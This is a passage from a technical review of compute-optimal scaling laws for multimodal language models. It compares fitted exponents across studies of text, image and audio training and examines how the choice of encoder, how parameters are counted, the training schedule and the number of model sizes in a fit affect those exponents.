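The study also can't show that images or sound are responsible, because Bethune's team fitted a single loss for the whole mixture, which would hide an unusual balance in any one modality. The training method is probably a large part of the explanation. The team compared their law with one for Quokka, a family of masked diffusion models for text, and the two agree at about 20 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. The optimal ratio for a text-only model of that size is therefore also about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio.

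### What the view predicts and what would refute it

The table shows how much the optimal number of training tokens would grow if model size grew a thousandfold, for example from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For sparse models, size means active parameters.

| Study and loss | a | b | Growth in best number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense, text | 0.47 | 0.53 | 2,400 times |
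| Tong and colleagues, dense, images | 0.37 | 0.63 | 130,000 times |
| Tong and colleagues, sparse, text | 0.41 | 0.59 | 21,000 times |
| Tong and colleagues, sparse, images | 0.36 | 0.64 | 220,000 times |
| Wu and colleagues, sparse, plain text | 0.65 | 0.35 | 41 times |
| Wu and colleagues, sparse, multimodal, ratio 0.1 | 0.686 | 0.314 | 24 times |
| Wu and colleagues, sparse, multimodal, ratio 0.3 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 67 times |
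| Bethune and colleagues, mixed loss | 0.55 | 0.45 | 330 times |

These figures range from 24-fold to 220,000-fold, which is too wide for a forecaster to estimate how much data a trillion-parameter model will need. But if the view is right, a dense trillion-parameter model trained on the amount of data that suits text will be far too large for its image data. A smaller model trained on more tokens with the same compute would have a lower image loss, and its advantage should be clearer than in the same comparison at a few billion parameters.

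Researchers could look for the effect without building a trillion-parameter model, but it would be small. In Tong's dense fit, the gap between the best model sizes for text and for images grows as C^0.10. It would double between budgets of 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, while in sparse models it would grow by about 40 percent. IsoFLOP curves for text are very flat near the bottom. If image curves are too, a test would need many runs at each budget, repeated with different random seeds, to distinguish a real change in the gap from noise.

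If the gap between the best sizes for text and images stayed constant as compute grew, the two would need different ratios of tokens to parameters but would follow the same exponents. The N^0.57 growth would then be wrong, and a developer could correct for images once and keep that correction at every scale. If the difference disappeared with another image encoder or other loss weights, it would come from the design of Tong's models rather than from images themselves. Nearly equal exponents for images in a comparable model would also count against the view, and some researchers have already reported them.

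Even if the view is correct, it may matter less for over-trained models. Bethune and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model on 6.4 trillion tokens, about 13 times the optimal amount under their law. A small model trained that far past the optimum for text may already have enough data for images. The conflict would be greatest for very large models, where developers don't have the compute to train so far past the optimum.

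## The view that the law needs terms for how kinds of data affect one another

Even if text, images and sound each have a scaling law, those laws may not predict the losses of a model trained on all three. The model uses the same parameters for all three, and the data may contain some of the same information, so training on images could make the model better or worse at text. Some researchers therefore keep the Chinchilla formula but add terms for these effects. These terms improve the fit to existing runs, but it's less clear that each one measures the effect it's named for.

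### Synergy against competition

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, reported more than 250 training runs on seven kinds of data: text, computer code, images, captioned images, speech, speech with transcripts, and molecules written as strings of symbols. They treated two datasets as different modalities if a model trained on one had more than three times its usual perplexity on the other. By this test, code and ordinary text are separate modalities.

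"Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models" first fitted the Chinchilla formula to each of seven kinds of data alone, using models with 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The loss exponent alpha ranged from 0.12 for captioned images to 0.37 for code and molecules. The allocation exponents from these fits vary less. The best model size would grow as C^0.41 for molecules and C^0.55 for text, where C is compute, with the other five kinds of data in between.

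The team then trained models on seven pairs of modalities, with half the tokens from each. If two kinds of data had nothing in common and did not get in each other's way, the joint model's loss would be the average of the two separate losses. The formula adds three terms to that average:

L(N, D1, D2) = [L1(N, D1) + L2(N, D2)]/2 − S + A12/N^alpha12 + B12/(D1 + D2)^beta12

L1 and L2 are the Chinchilla formulas for the separate modalities, and D1 and D2 are their token counts. S is a constant for synergy, the reduction in loss from what the two modalities have in common. The last two terms represent competition, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. Competition cancels synergy at a point that Aghajanyan's team call the competition barrier. Beyond it, one model trained on both modalities does better on average than two models of the same size, each trained on the same number of tokens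 of its own modality.

For speech and text, they calculated that reaching the barrier with the least compute would take a model with 28.35 billion parameters trained on 45.12 billion tokens, or about 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP. To test this, they trained models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters on speech, on text and on both. The largest joint model, trained on about 50 billion tokens, crossed the barrier, with a perplexity lower than the average for the two separate models. It had about 4.5 times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit the formula.

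The prediction succeeded, but for only one pair of modalities. The formula makes a crossing inevitable for any pair with S above zero, because the competition terms shrink towards zero. The test was therefore mainly about where the crossing happens, and it could not locate that point precisely because it included no model between 2.7 and 30 billion parameters. The formula predicts an average, so it can't show whether speech helped text, text helped speech, or both.

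Synergy in this sense means only a lower average loss. *MIBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that require combining an image with text, uses the word for the ability to combine them. On its harder tasks, Qwen2.5-VL models with up to 72 billion parameters stayed below 50 percent accuracy.

### Three additions to the Chinchilla formula

Khandelwal and colleagues tried to separate these effects by cause and direction. They trained 268 mixture-of-experts models on up to 150 billion tokens of text, captioned images and audio. The models came in six sizes, from 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters. Some runs used one modality, and others combined two or three in different proportions. In some runs, the team repeated a small set of images or recordings up to five times.

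Their law starts from the Chinchilla formula, with separate constants for each modality. They then replace the parameter count, N, and the token count, D, with effective numbers of parameters and tokens.

The change to N allows for capacity sharing. A model that also has to learn images can't devote all its parameters to text. If h is the modality's share of the training tokens, its effective number of parameters is

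N × exp(c × (1 − h))

A negative c means that other data reduces the capacity available to this modality. When the modality makes up all the data, h is 1 and the effective number is N.

Transfer between modalities changes the effective number of tokens. The simplest way to account for this would be to add each image token to the text total as some fraction of a text token. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses such exchange rates. To predict the loss on captions, it counts a token from an illustrated document as 0.18 of a caption token. But if images harm text, the fraction is negative, and enough images would push the total below zero, where a power law is undefined. Khandelwal's team therefore multiplies the token count by exp(v × h'), where h' is the other modality's share of the data and v is the transfer coefficient. The coefficient is positive if the other modality helps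 and negative if it interferes. Each direction has its own coefficient, so the effect of images on text can differ from the effect of text on images.

Repetition also changes the effective number of tokens. If the model passes through the same data r times, the data counts as

φ(r) = 1 + R × (1 − exp(−(r − 1)/R))

passes through fresh data. The first pass counts in full, and each later one adds less. The total can never exceed 1 + R, so R is the most that repetition can add. The full law for one modality is then

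L = E + A/[N × exp(c × (1 − h))]^alpha + B/[U × φ(r) × exp(v1 × h1 + v2 × h2)]^beta

where U is the number of different tokens, and h1 and h2 are the shares of the other two modalities. For a single modality without repetition, this reduces to the Chinchilla formula.

Aghajanyan's constant, S, has no equivalent in the law. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that with unlimited text and capacity, images could not lower the loss on text, so other modalities should not affect the floor, E. They accept that a constant would make sense if the loss measured how well a model predicts an image and its caption together, since each contains information about the other. So the disagreement is partly about which loss the law should predict.

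### What the coefficients imply

The table gives the coefficients fitted to all the runs and those from two checks. In the first check, the team refitted the law four times, each time leaving out one of the four middle model sizes, and the table shows the mean and standard deviation of the results. In the second, they refitted it without the largest size.

| Coefficient | All runs | One middle size left out | Largest size left out |
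|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer (v), vision to text | −0.558 | −0.635 ± 0.245 | −0.277 |
| Transfer, text to vision | −0.583 | −0.651 ± 0.088 | −0.686 |
| Transfer, vision to audio | −0.795 | −0.798 ± 0.093 | −0.527 |
| Transfer, text to audio | −0.102 | −0.411 ± 0.327 | −0.298 |
| Transfer, audio to text | 0.146 | 0.009 ± 0.366 | 0.457 |
| Transfer, audio to vision | 0.130 | 0.104 ± 0.231 | 0.051 |
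| Capacity (c), text | −0.457 | −0.439 ± 0.109 | −0.706 |
| Capacity, vision | −0.846 | −0.767 ± 0.079 | −0.847 |
| Capacity, audio | −1.873 | −1.471 ± 0.456 | −1.724 |
| Repetition (R), vision | 0.998 | 1.138 ± 0.142 | 1.265 |
| Repetition, audio | 1.758 | 1.745 ± 0.132 | 1.640 |

Text and images interfere with each other, and images interfere most with audio. The two coefficients for audio's effect on text and images are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so Khandelwal's team treats both as zero.

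The paper's example is a model trained on 1 trillion text tokens, with 100 billion vision tokens added. Vision then makes up one eleventh of the data, and −0.558 × 1/11 is about −0.051. The text counts as 1 trillion × exp(−0.051), or about 950 billion tokens, so the images cancel about 50 billion tokens of text. Even so, the loss barely changes. With a beta of 0.337 for text, the data term rises by about 1.7 percent. Capacity sharing reduces the effective number of parameters for text by about 4 percent, which raises the model-size term by about 1.4 percent. Both terms belong to the part of the loss above the floor, so the total loss rises by a smaller percentage.

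Mixing hurts audio much more. One of the team's mixtures has 100 billion text tokens, 45 billion vision tokens and 5 billion audio tokens. In that mixture, the audio counts as about 3.7 billion tokens and gets only about 16 percent of the model's capacity. By the fitted formula, interference raises the data term for audio by about 17 percent, while capacity sharing raises the model-size term by about 80 percent. The large transfer coefficient from vision to audio therefore accounts for the smaller part of the harm.

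As long as the proportions of the mixture and the number of passes stay fixed, the added factors change only A and B in the Chinchilla rule. This changes the best number of tokens per parameter but not how fast the best model size grows with compute. In the audio example, the best model for a given compute budget is about 1.7 times as large as it would be without the added factors.

With all the runs included, the best model size and token count both grow as C^0.50 for text, and the published exponents for vision are the same. However, the paper gives two values of alpha for vision, 0.50 and 0.568, and the second would lower the model-size exponent to 0.47. The model-size exponent for audio is higher, at 0.62. The vision result counts against the claim by Tong's team that, for images, the number of tokens must grow much faster than the number of parameters, although Khandelwal's vision loss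 also includes the text accompanying each picture.

That mixture of tasks also affects the transfer coefficients. Half of the vision data trained the model to predict a caption from an image, and the other half to predict an image from a caption. When the team fitted the two tasks separately, the coefficient from text to vision was +0.400 for understanding images and −0.716 for generating them. In a mixture that is half text, these coefficients would make the vision data worth about 22 percent more for understanding and about 30 percent less for generation. The combined coefficient of −0.583 therefore describes neither task well, and it has the wrong sign for a developer who wants a model that can describe images but not generate them.

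When a model trains on the same vision data repeatedly, the second pass is worth 63 percent of a fresh pass, the third 23 percent and the fifth only 3 percent. Audio data loses value a little more slowly, with the third pass worth 43 percent and the fifth 14 percent. However often a developer repeats the data, its total value cannot exceed about 2.0 fresh passes for vision or 2.76 for audio. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that after two passes, compute is better used on new data or a larger model. They note that earlier work found text stayed useful for about four passes, but that mixture-of-experts models seem to overfit repeated text sooner than dense models. The low limits for images and sound may therefore come partly from the type of model.

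### How well the law predicts new runs

For their held-out run, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model from scratch on 200 billion tokens, 185 billion of them text. The law predicted the model's vision loss to within 0.1 percent, but its predictions were 2.5 percent too high for text and 2.1 percent too low for audio.

These percentages make the law look more accurate than it is, because much of each loss is a floor that scale can't reduce. The model's text loss was 2.43 nats and the fitted floor is 1.91, which leaves 0.52 nats above the floor. The error of 0.06 nats is about 12 percent of that. The audio error is a similar share of the audio loss above its floor.

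The team also report a correlation of 0.999 between the nine predicted and observed losses in their three held-out runs. This adds little evidence, because losses differ so much between kinds of data (about 2.6 nats for text, 5.2 for audio and 6.4 for vision) that using only those three averages as predictions would give a correlation of about 0.997.

The law's one large error came when the team continued training a finished text model on 10 billion text tokens, 20 billion vision tokens and 20 billion audio tokens. The law predicted a text loss of 2.60 nats, but the observed loss was 2.78. Text loss jumped when the new data was added, and the team think 10 billion text tokens were too few for it to recover. In a second run with 40 billion text tokens and less of the other data, the text prediction was only 1 percent off. The formula uses the total amount of each kind of data but not the order,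 so it can't represent this kind of forgetting.

To show how a developer might use the law, Khandelwal's team planned a model with 120 billion parameters, 29 billion of them active, and a budget of 15 trillion tokens. In their example, the developer has 15 trillion text tokens, 1 trillion vision tokens and 500 billion audio tokens, and cares equally about how far each of the three losses is above its floor. Under the law, the developer should use only 9.7 trillion of the text tokens and go through the vision data 2.6 times and the audio data 5.3 times.

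This seems to contradict the advice to stop after two passes. A likely reason is that repeated tokens still count towards a modality's share of the mixture. Repeating the audio raises its share from about 3 percent to about 18 percent, which by the formula gives it about 30 percent more effective capacity. So the plan may repeat audio partly because this gives it more capacity, even though the model learns little new from the later passes.

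The plan also extends the law to a model with about 14 times as many parameters as the largest one used in the fit, trained on 100 times as many tokens. When the team fitted the law to only the two smallest sizes and predicted losses at the largest, the worst error was 8.3 percent. The largest size has 12.6 times as many parameters as the second-smallest, excluding embeddings. With five sizes in the fit, the worst error fell to 2.5 percent.

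Khandelwal and colleagues warn against treating the coefficients as universal. Other tokenizers, training objectives, arrangements of experts or standards of data quality could change them, so they offer the formula as something developers can refit to their own models. They expect the ranking of data mixtures to be more stable than the numbers.

### Data that comes in pairs

Neither law distinguishes between a picture with its own caption and a picture alongside unrelated text. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that this difference matters and that earlier studies never isolated it. They kept the amount of each modality fixed and varied only how much of the data was paired.

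They divide the information two inputs give about an answer into four channels. Some is in both inputs, some is only in the first, some is only in the second, and some appears only when a model combines them. One of their tasks has an example of each. The model receives a picture of four digits and a recording of four spoken digits, and has to give four answers. One answer is only in the picture, one is only in the recording, and one is in both. The fourth is the last digit of the sum of one number from the picture and one from the recording, so neither input alone gives any information about it.

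Their law has a separate data term for each channel:

L = E + A/N^alpha + L_R + L_U1 + L_U2 + L_S

L_R, the term for information found in both inputs, falls with more data of either kind. L_U1 and L_U2 each fall with more data of one kind. L_S, the term for joint information, falls only with more paired data. In the digit task, extra unpaired pictures and recordings improved the first three answers but never improved the sum.

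The sum also had a threshold number of pairs, below which the model did no better than chance and above which its loss on the sum began to fall. With 64,000 examples of each modality, the threshold was about 40,000 pairs when joint information made up a quarter of what the model had to learn, and 12,000 when it made up three quarters. It also depended on the type of network. The constants in Ma and Narayanan's proposed formula would put the threshold much lower, at about 2,900 pairs, so its exact position is unsettled.

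A second task, judging whether a sentence is true of two photographs, depends almost entirely on joint information. Some training runs never rose above chance, and the fitted curve implies that half of runs would rise above chance with about 2,550 pairs. In a third task, answering ordinary questions about pictures, the answer can often be guessed from the question alone. Joint information made up only about 6 percent of what the model could learn on this task, and no threshold appeared.

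Below the threshold, extra pictures make extra recordings more valuable, because together they supply the missing pairs. A fixed synergy constant can't describe this effect, because it lowers the loss by the same amount however much data there is.

Ma and Narayanan report an average error of 3.2 percent for their law, compared with 10.4 percent for the best extension of a published law. Both figures come from a single test, in which they fitted each law to data that was less than half paired and predicted the loss on fully paired data. When they predicted results for larger datasets instead, the errors were 4.5 and 5.1 percent, respectively. The 3.2 percent is also the result for the best of 16 versions of their law, which had errors as high as 11.1 percent on the first test. That best version has 12 fitted constants, while the extended published law has 8.

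These results all come from small classification tasks. The digit model had fewer than 500,000 parameters, the picture-question model was a small network on top of frozen encoders, and the largest model, with 210 million parameters, was already pretrained. The four channels are defined using each task's right answer. A model that learns to predict the next token across every kind of data has no such label, and Ma and Narayanan leave that case to later work. Their results are good evidence that pairing can matter, but not that a large generative model will have a similar threshold.

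### Do the extra terms explain or only fit?

Khandelwal's team removed each of their additions in turn and refitted the law. The average error rose by 49 percent without repetition and by 38 percent without capacity sharing. Removing transfer hardly changed the average error and raised the worst error only from 2.2 to 2.6 percent, although it left the law with six fewer constants. When they fitted the law to the four smallest model sizes and predicted the largest, the version without transfer was more accurate, with a typical error of 1.4 percent instead of 2.2. Transfer did help when they fitted the law to only the two smallest sizes. Overall, the coefficients that describe which modality harms which contribute least to the predictions.

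Interference may still be present. In a mixture of two modalities, the capacity term and the transfer term both depend on the other modality's share of the data. Researchers can separate them in a fit only by whether the harm shrinks as the model grows or as the data grows. If the fit leaves out one term, the other can absorb much of its effect.

The sizes of the coefficients are therefore uncertain. The effect of vision on text is −0.558 when fitted to all the runs, −0.277 without the largest models and −0.037 with only the two smallest model sizes. In the trillion-token example, the images would cancel about 50, 25 or 3 billion text tokens, respectively. The direction of the effect is more certain, because text and images interfere with each other in all of these fits.

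In one group of runs that tests the effect on text more directly, Khandelwal and colleagues kept text at 100 billion of 150 billion tokens and replaced some of the vision data with audio. Because the share of text was constant, the capacity term was too, and only transfer could affect the text loss. The fitted coefficients imply that the same text should be worth about 10 percent more tokens in the mixture with the least vision than in the one with the most. That would change the data term by only about 3 percent, and the team describe the measured text loss as flat. An effect this small is hard to establish from a fit, and experiments that compare text loss with and without images are a better way to look for it.

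The repetition term predicts well but misses an effect of model size. In the formula, the data term does not depend on model size, so repeating data should raise loss by the same amount in small and large models. In the experiments, the increase was barely visible in the two smallest models and grew with size.

There is some evidence that the terms correspond to real processes. Khandelwal's team found that their models sent text, images and audio to the same experts in almost the same proportions. This fits the idea that modalities compete for shared capacity, though it doesn't show that the sharing causes the harm. Aghajanyan and colleagues noticed that the loss on one modality sometimes stopped falling while training continued. In one run on speech and text, the speech loss stalled for about 15,000 steps. Such pauses were rarer in larger models, and their frequency correlated with the fitted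 exponent alpha12. The pauses are measured separately from the final losses, so the correlation suggests that the competition term describes something that happens during training. However, the correlation is based on no more than seven pairs of modalities.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) suggests a way to test the capacity term. It reports that simple tasks in one modality help the other, while complex ones compete with it for capacity. Giving each modality its own feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, reduced this competition. Sharing the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, helped the modalities support each other. If c measures competition for shared parameters, it should move towards zero in a model with separate feed-forward networks. If it stays the same, the term is probably only a convenient way to fit the curve.

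## Why the measured exponents disagree

The studies behind the three views differ on how fast the best model size grows with compute, with estimates of the exponent a ranging from 0.36 to 0.69. Some of this spread may come from real differences between text, images and sound. But the teams also used different encodings, training objectives and ways of counting, and these choices can change a by as much as the reported differences between modalities.

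### The exponents side by side

In the table, "sparse" means mixture-of-experts, and a dash means the models were trained on text alone. The compute ranges for Shukor's, Wu's and Khandelwal's teams are rough estimates from their model sizes and token counts.

| Study and loss | a | b | Objective | Image or audio input | Parameters counted | Estimator | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
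| Hoffmann and colleagues, text | 0.49 | 0.51 | Next token | — | All | IsoFLOP | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 |
| Shukor and colleagues, dense, average text loss | 0.526 | 0.473 | Next text token | Raw patches | All | Formula | 5 × 10^17 to 8 × 10^21 |
| Shukor and colleagues, sparse, average text loss | 0.361 | 0.656 | Next text token | Raw patches | Active | Formula | 5 × 10^17 to 10^22 |
| Tong and colleagues, dense, text | 0.47 | 0.53 | Next token | Pretrained features | Active | IsoFLOP | Up to 10^21 |
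| Tong and colleagues, dense, images | 0.37 | 0.63 | Denoising | Pretrained features | Active | IsoFLOP | Up to 10^21 |
| Tong and colleagues, sparse, text | 0.41 | 0.59 | Next token | Pretrained features | Active | IsoFLOP | Up to 10^21 |
| Tong and colleagues, sparse, images | 0.36 | 0.64 | Denoising | Pretrained features | Active | IsoFLOP | Up to 10^21 |
| Wu and colleagues, sparse, plain text | 0.65 | 0.35 | Next text token | Raw patches | Active, without embeddings | IsoFLOP, unfinished runs | Up to 9 × 10^20 |
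| Wu and colleagues, sparse, text with images | 0.62 to 0.69 | 0.31 to 0.38 | Next text token | Raw patches | Active, without embeddings | IsoFLOP, unfinished runs | Up to 3 × 10^20 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, sparse, text | 0.50 | 0.50 | Next token | Discrete codes | Total, with embeddings | Formula | 8 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, sparse, vision | 0.50 | 0.50 | Next token | Discrete codes | Total, with embeddings | Formula | 8 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 |
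| Khandelwal and colleagues, sparse, audio | 0.62 | 0.38 | Next token | Discrete codes | Total, with embeddings | Formula | 8 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 |
| Manakul and colleagues (SODA), speech and text | 0.37 | 0.58 | Next token | Discrete codes | All | IsoFLOP | 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 |

Plain text alone accounts for much of the spread, from 0.41 in Tong's sparse models to 0.65 in Wu's.

### What the choice of exponent does to a forecast

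Suppose a developer has trained a sparse model with 1 billion active parameters on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and then gets 1,000 times the compute. With Tong's exponent for text, 0.41, the new model should have 17 billion active parameters and train on about 1.2 trillion tokens, or 69 tokens per active parameter. With Wu's exponent, 0.65, it should have 89 billion active parameters and train on about 220 billion tokens, or 2.5 per active parameter.

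The effect on loss would be much smaller. The corrected Chinchilla formula describes dense text models, so it is only a rough guide here, but it puts the best size for this budget at about 32 billion parameters. A model with 17 billion would have a loss about 0.006 nats higher, and one with 89 billion about 0.014 nats higher, equivalent to wasting about 14 and 30 percent of the compute, respectively. An error in a therefore matters little for predicting loss, but it matters a great deal for forecasting data demand or running costs, because the two recommendations differ fivefold in how much data the developer needs and in how much compute the finished model uses per token.

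### Image encodings and training objectives

Tong's exponent for images is 0.37 and Khandelwal's is 0.50, but the two studies differ in both encoding and objective.

Khandelwal's vision loss also mixes two tasks, describing images and generating them. Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the tasks separately, re-estimating the floor, the constants A and B, and the transfer coefficients, but they apparently kept the same alpha and beta instead of estimating a separate a for each task. The separate fits therefore can't show whether generating images needs a different balance of model size and data from describing them.

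Other studies give little reason to think that denoising itself makes a model need more data. Ramapuram's speech models also learn by removing noise from continuous inputs, and their a is 0.59, well above Tong's 0.37 for images. Bethune's team trained models to fill in hidden tokens, a related method, and got 0.55 for a mixture of text, images and speech. The three audio studies that used next-token prediction also disagree with each other, reporting 0.37, 0.49 and 0.62.

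Changing only how the data is divided into tokens has had a modest effect on the exponent a. In Henighan's experiments, a was 0.64 with 256 codes per picture and 0.70 with 1,024. In Cuervo and Marxer's, merging speech tokens into longer ones raised a from 0.49 to about 0.52.

A pretrained encoder may matter more. For text that accompanies images, Chen's team found that a was 0.464 with an encoder and 0.570 without one. The 0.106 difference is about as large as the gap between text and images in Tong's dense models. An encoder that has already learned to interpret images leaves less for the main model to do, so adding parameters may help less. If the encoder lowered Tong's image exponent by the same amount, it would be about 0.48 without the encoder, and the gap with text would disappear. This is speculative, because Chen's team measured text loss and Tong's team measured image loss.

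Tong and colleagues have done part of the work needed for a test. They trained models on raw pixels, on the output of two image-compression networks and on features from three pretrained encoders, always with 256 tokens per image. But they compared these encodings at only one model size, so the results don't give a value of the exponent a for any of them.

### How researchers count parameters and compute

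Switching between total and active parameter counts would have almost no effect on the exponent a in Khandelwal and colleagues' models, as long as both counts exclude embeddings, which rules out this choice as a cause of the disagreement. In all six models, the total count is about 4.6 times the active count, and multiplying every parameter count by the same number leaves the exponents unchanged.

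Embeddings make a difference because they don't grow in proportion to the rest of the model. They are also unusually large in this study because the image codes roughly double the vocabulary. In the smallest model, they account for 205 million of the 457 million parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the total parameter count grows 18-fold with embeddings and 28-fold without them, while the active parameter count with embeddings grows 10-fold.

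These growth rates allow a rough conversion of the text exponent between ways of counting parameters. The published value of 0.50 counts total parameters, including embeddings. It becomes about 0.54 without embeddings, and about 0.44 with active parameters plus embeddings. The same models and losses can therefore give exponents about 0.10 apart, depending only on which parameters the researchers count.

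Wu's team leave out embeddings, which probably raises their exponents. Researchers often exclude the model's last layer along with the embeddings, although it also uses compute. With a vocabulary of 131,000, the size of Khandelwal's text vocabulary, this layer would add 84 million parameters to Wu's 71-million-parameter model but only 268 million to the 3-billion-parameter one. Including it would lower a from 0.65 to about 0.60. The correction depends on the vocabulary Wu's team used, but it is unlikely to close the gap with the other studies by itself.

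Some teams calculate compute from all training tokens, while Wu and colleagues calculate it separately for text and multimodal data. At a fixed mixture, this can't change the exponents. If there are r multimodal tokens for each text token, then

total compute = (1 + r) × text compute

and the factor 1 + r is the same at every scale. It affects the constant in the law but not the slope. The exponents would change only if developers altered the mixture as compute grew, or if part of the cost did not grow with the main model. A vision encoder of fixed size is such a cost, which is why including it lowered a so sharply in Chen's study.

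### Losses from unfinished runs

Like Hoffmann's team, Shukor and colleagues lowered the learning rate before each run ended. They held it constant until a final phase, then reduced it. Tong's default schedule lowers the rate to 5 percent of its peak by the end of training. Wu and colleagues instead trained each model once for each mixture and recorded its training loss at many points while the learning rate was still at its peak. This takes much less compute, since one run supplies losses for many compute budgets, but each loss is higher than it would be if the run had ended at that point with the learning rate lowered.

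The missing decay may not matter much, because Porian's team found that decay was not essential to the Chinchilla result. Wu's long warmup is more of a concern, because the same team found that an overlong warmup was one reason Kaplan's exponent was too high. Wu's warmup lasts 2,000 steps of about 8.4 million tokens each, or 16.8 billion tokens. At the ideal 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than about 840 million parameters would finish training before the warmup ended.

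At 10^20 FLOP, for example, Wu's 3-billion-parameter model has processed only 5.6 billion tokens and is a third of the way through its warmup. The 340-million-parameter model has processed 49 billion and finished its warmup long before. The larger model therefore looks worse than it should, which lowers the estimated best size. This bias fades at higher budgets, where all the models have finished their warmup. Because the estimated best size is too low at small budgets and about right at large ones, the line between them is too steep. This may be part of the reason Wu's values of a are the highest in the table.

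Learning rates could also distort the comparison between model sizes. Wu's team lowered the peak rate from 0.0026 for their smallest model to 0.0003 for their largest, and Khandelwal's team also adjusted it for size. Tong's default is 0.0003. If their scaling runs used that rate at every size, it probably suited some sizes better than others. Porian's team also had to correct this problem. It's hard to predict which way an untuned rate would move Tong's exponents, and the effect might differ between the text and image losses.

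The choice of estimator matters too, since Wu's two methods differed by 0.07 on the same runs and SODA's by about 0.02.

### Dense models, sparse models and text-only controls

In both studies that compare the two designs, the exponent a is lower for sparse models than for dense ones, though the difference is only 0.01 for images in Tong's study. Shukor's team attribute the difference to the larger total number of parameters in sparse models. They also tried a law with an extra term for sparsity and reached similar conclusions.

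Text-only mixture-of-experts models don't consistently need faster growth in data. Khandelwal and colleagues quote exponents of 0.51 for model size (a) and 0.49 for data from *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of text-only mixture-of-experts models by Changxin Tian and colleagues (not the team behind *NaViL*). These are almost the same as the corrected Chinchilla exponents for dense models. Wu's team also trained some models on text alone, and a was again close to 0.65. Training on images can't explain this difference of about 0.14 between two sets of sparse text-only models.

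One reason may be that sparse models have more settings to choose. Their loss depends on the number of experts and how many of them process each token, as well as on active parameters and training tokens. Tong and colleagues raised the number of experts from 32 to 1,008 while keeping active parameters near 1.5 billion. Total parameters grew from 2.3 billion to 51.5 billion, and both text and images benefited. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, a 2026 paper by Wan and colleagues, therefore relates the compute budget to the model's whole configuration. A value of a for sparse models describes one way of enlarging them, such as making every layer wider while keeping the number of experts fixed. A developer who also adds experts might get a different exponent.

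Models described as "dense" also differ in design. In Hoffmann's dense models, every token uses the same network. Tong's default model has separate feed-forward networks for text and image tokens, so only 1.5 billion of its 2.3 billion parameters are used for any one token.

Khandelwal's team suggest that sparsity is one reason why their audio exponent, 0.62, is so much higher than SODA's 0.37. In Shukor's and Tong's comparisons, however, sparsity lowered the exponent. Khandelwal's team also suggest that their filtered recordings contain more information per token, which is plausible but untested. Khandelwal's study and SODA also differ in their audio codes (40 and 100 tokens per second), mixtures and estimators.

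### Few model sizes and missing error bars

A fitted exponent can also be wrong because the models it comes from are too similar in size. Khandelwal and colleagues refitted their law to smaller sets of models to test how well it predicts losses at the largest size. They report alpha and beta for each refit, from which one can calculate a:

| Model sizes in the fit | Text | Vision | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
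| Two smallest | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Three smallest | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Four smallest | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Five smallest | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| All six | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The vision value for all six sizes uses the higher of the paper's two alphas, which gives 0.47 instead of 0.50. Every row uses the same data, tokenizer, objective and method of counting parameters, yet the exponent a ranges from 0.38 to 0.69 for vision and from 0.12 to 0.62 for audio. With only the three smallest sizes, the vision exponent is close to Tong's and the audio exponent matches SODA's. These matches are probably coincidences, but a team that had stopped at 1.4 billion total parameters could have published them as evidence that images and sound need much more data.

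The extreme values come from fits with too few sizes to determine so many constants, so they exaggerate the uncertainty in the full fit. The audio exponent barely changes once four sizes are included. But the text exponent still changes by 0.12 between four sizes and five, which is more than Tong's gap between text and images.

A narrow range of token counts or model sizes can also make the exponents uncertain. Khandelwal's audio data runs only from 5 to 25 billion tokens, a factor of five. When the team refitted the law to random subsets with 90 percent of the data points, beta for audio averaged 0.524 with a standard deviation of 0.173. Shukor's team varied token counts by a factor of 1,600 but model sizes by only about 13, and resampling their runs gave a standard deviation of 0.029 for beta and 0.101 for alpha. Uncertainty in alpha may also affect their result for sparse models, where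 a is so low mainly because alpha is 0.71, more than twice its value in dense models. They give no error for the sparse alpha.

Wu's fits include few model sizes at the largest compute budgets. The team kept a budget only if at least three models had reached it, which limits the text fits to budgets of about 9 × 10^20 FLOP or less. At that limit, the three models have 590 million, 874 million and 3 billion active parameters. A parabola passes exactly through any three points, so the fit leaves no residuals from which to estimate the error in its minimum.

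Random variation between runs can also shift the measured exponents. Khandelwal's team trained their smallest and largest models with three random seeds each, found that the loss varied by less than 0.3 percent, and used a single seed after that. One seed is enough for predicting loss, but IsoFLOP curves are so flat near the minimum that noise of this size could change the estimated best model size by a factor of two. SODA's seven compute budgets span a factor of 100. If they were evenly spaced on a log scale and the best size were wrong by a factor of two at the largest budget only, the exponent a would change by about 0.10.

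Tong's team don't report errors for their exponents. They measure text and image losses on the same models, so some errors will affect both equally and cancel out in the comparison, but noise in the position of each minimum may not. The gap of 0.10 between text and images may well be real, but the published fits don't establish it, and the evidence for the gap of 0.05 in sparse models is weaker still.

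### Which disagreements are about the data?

In text-only training, measured values of the exponent a range from 0.41 to 0.65, which roughly shows how much methods alone can change it. The text datasets also differ, but Hoffmann's team found a between 0.49 and 0.53 on three of them, so the choice of text is unlikely to explain the range. Most of it must come from differences in the models and in how the exponent was measured.

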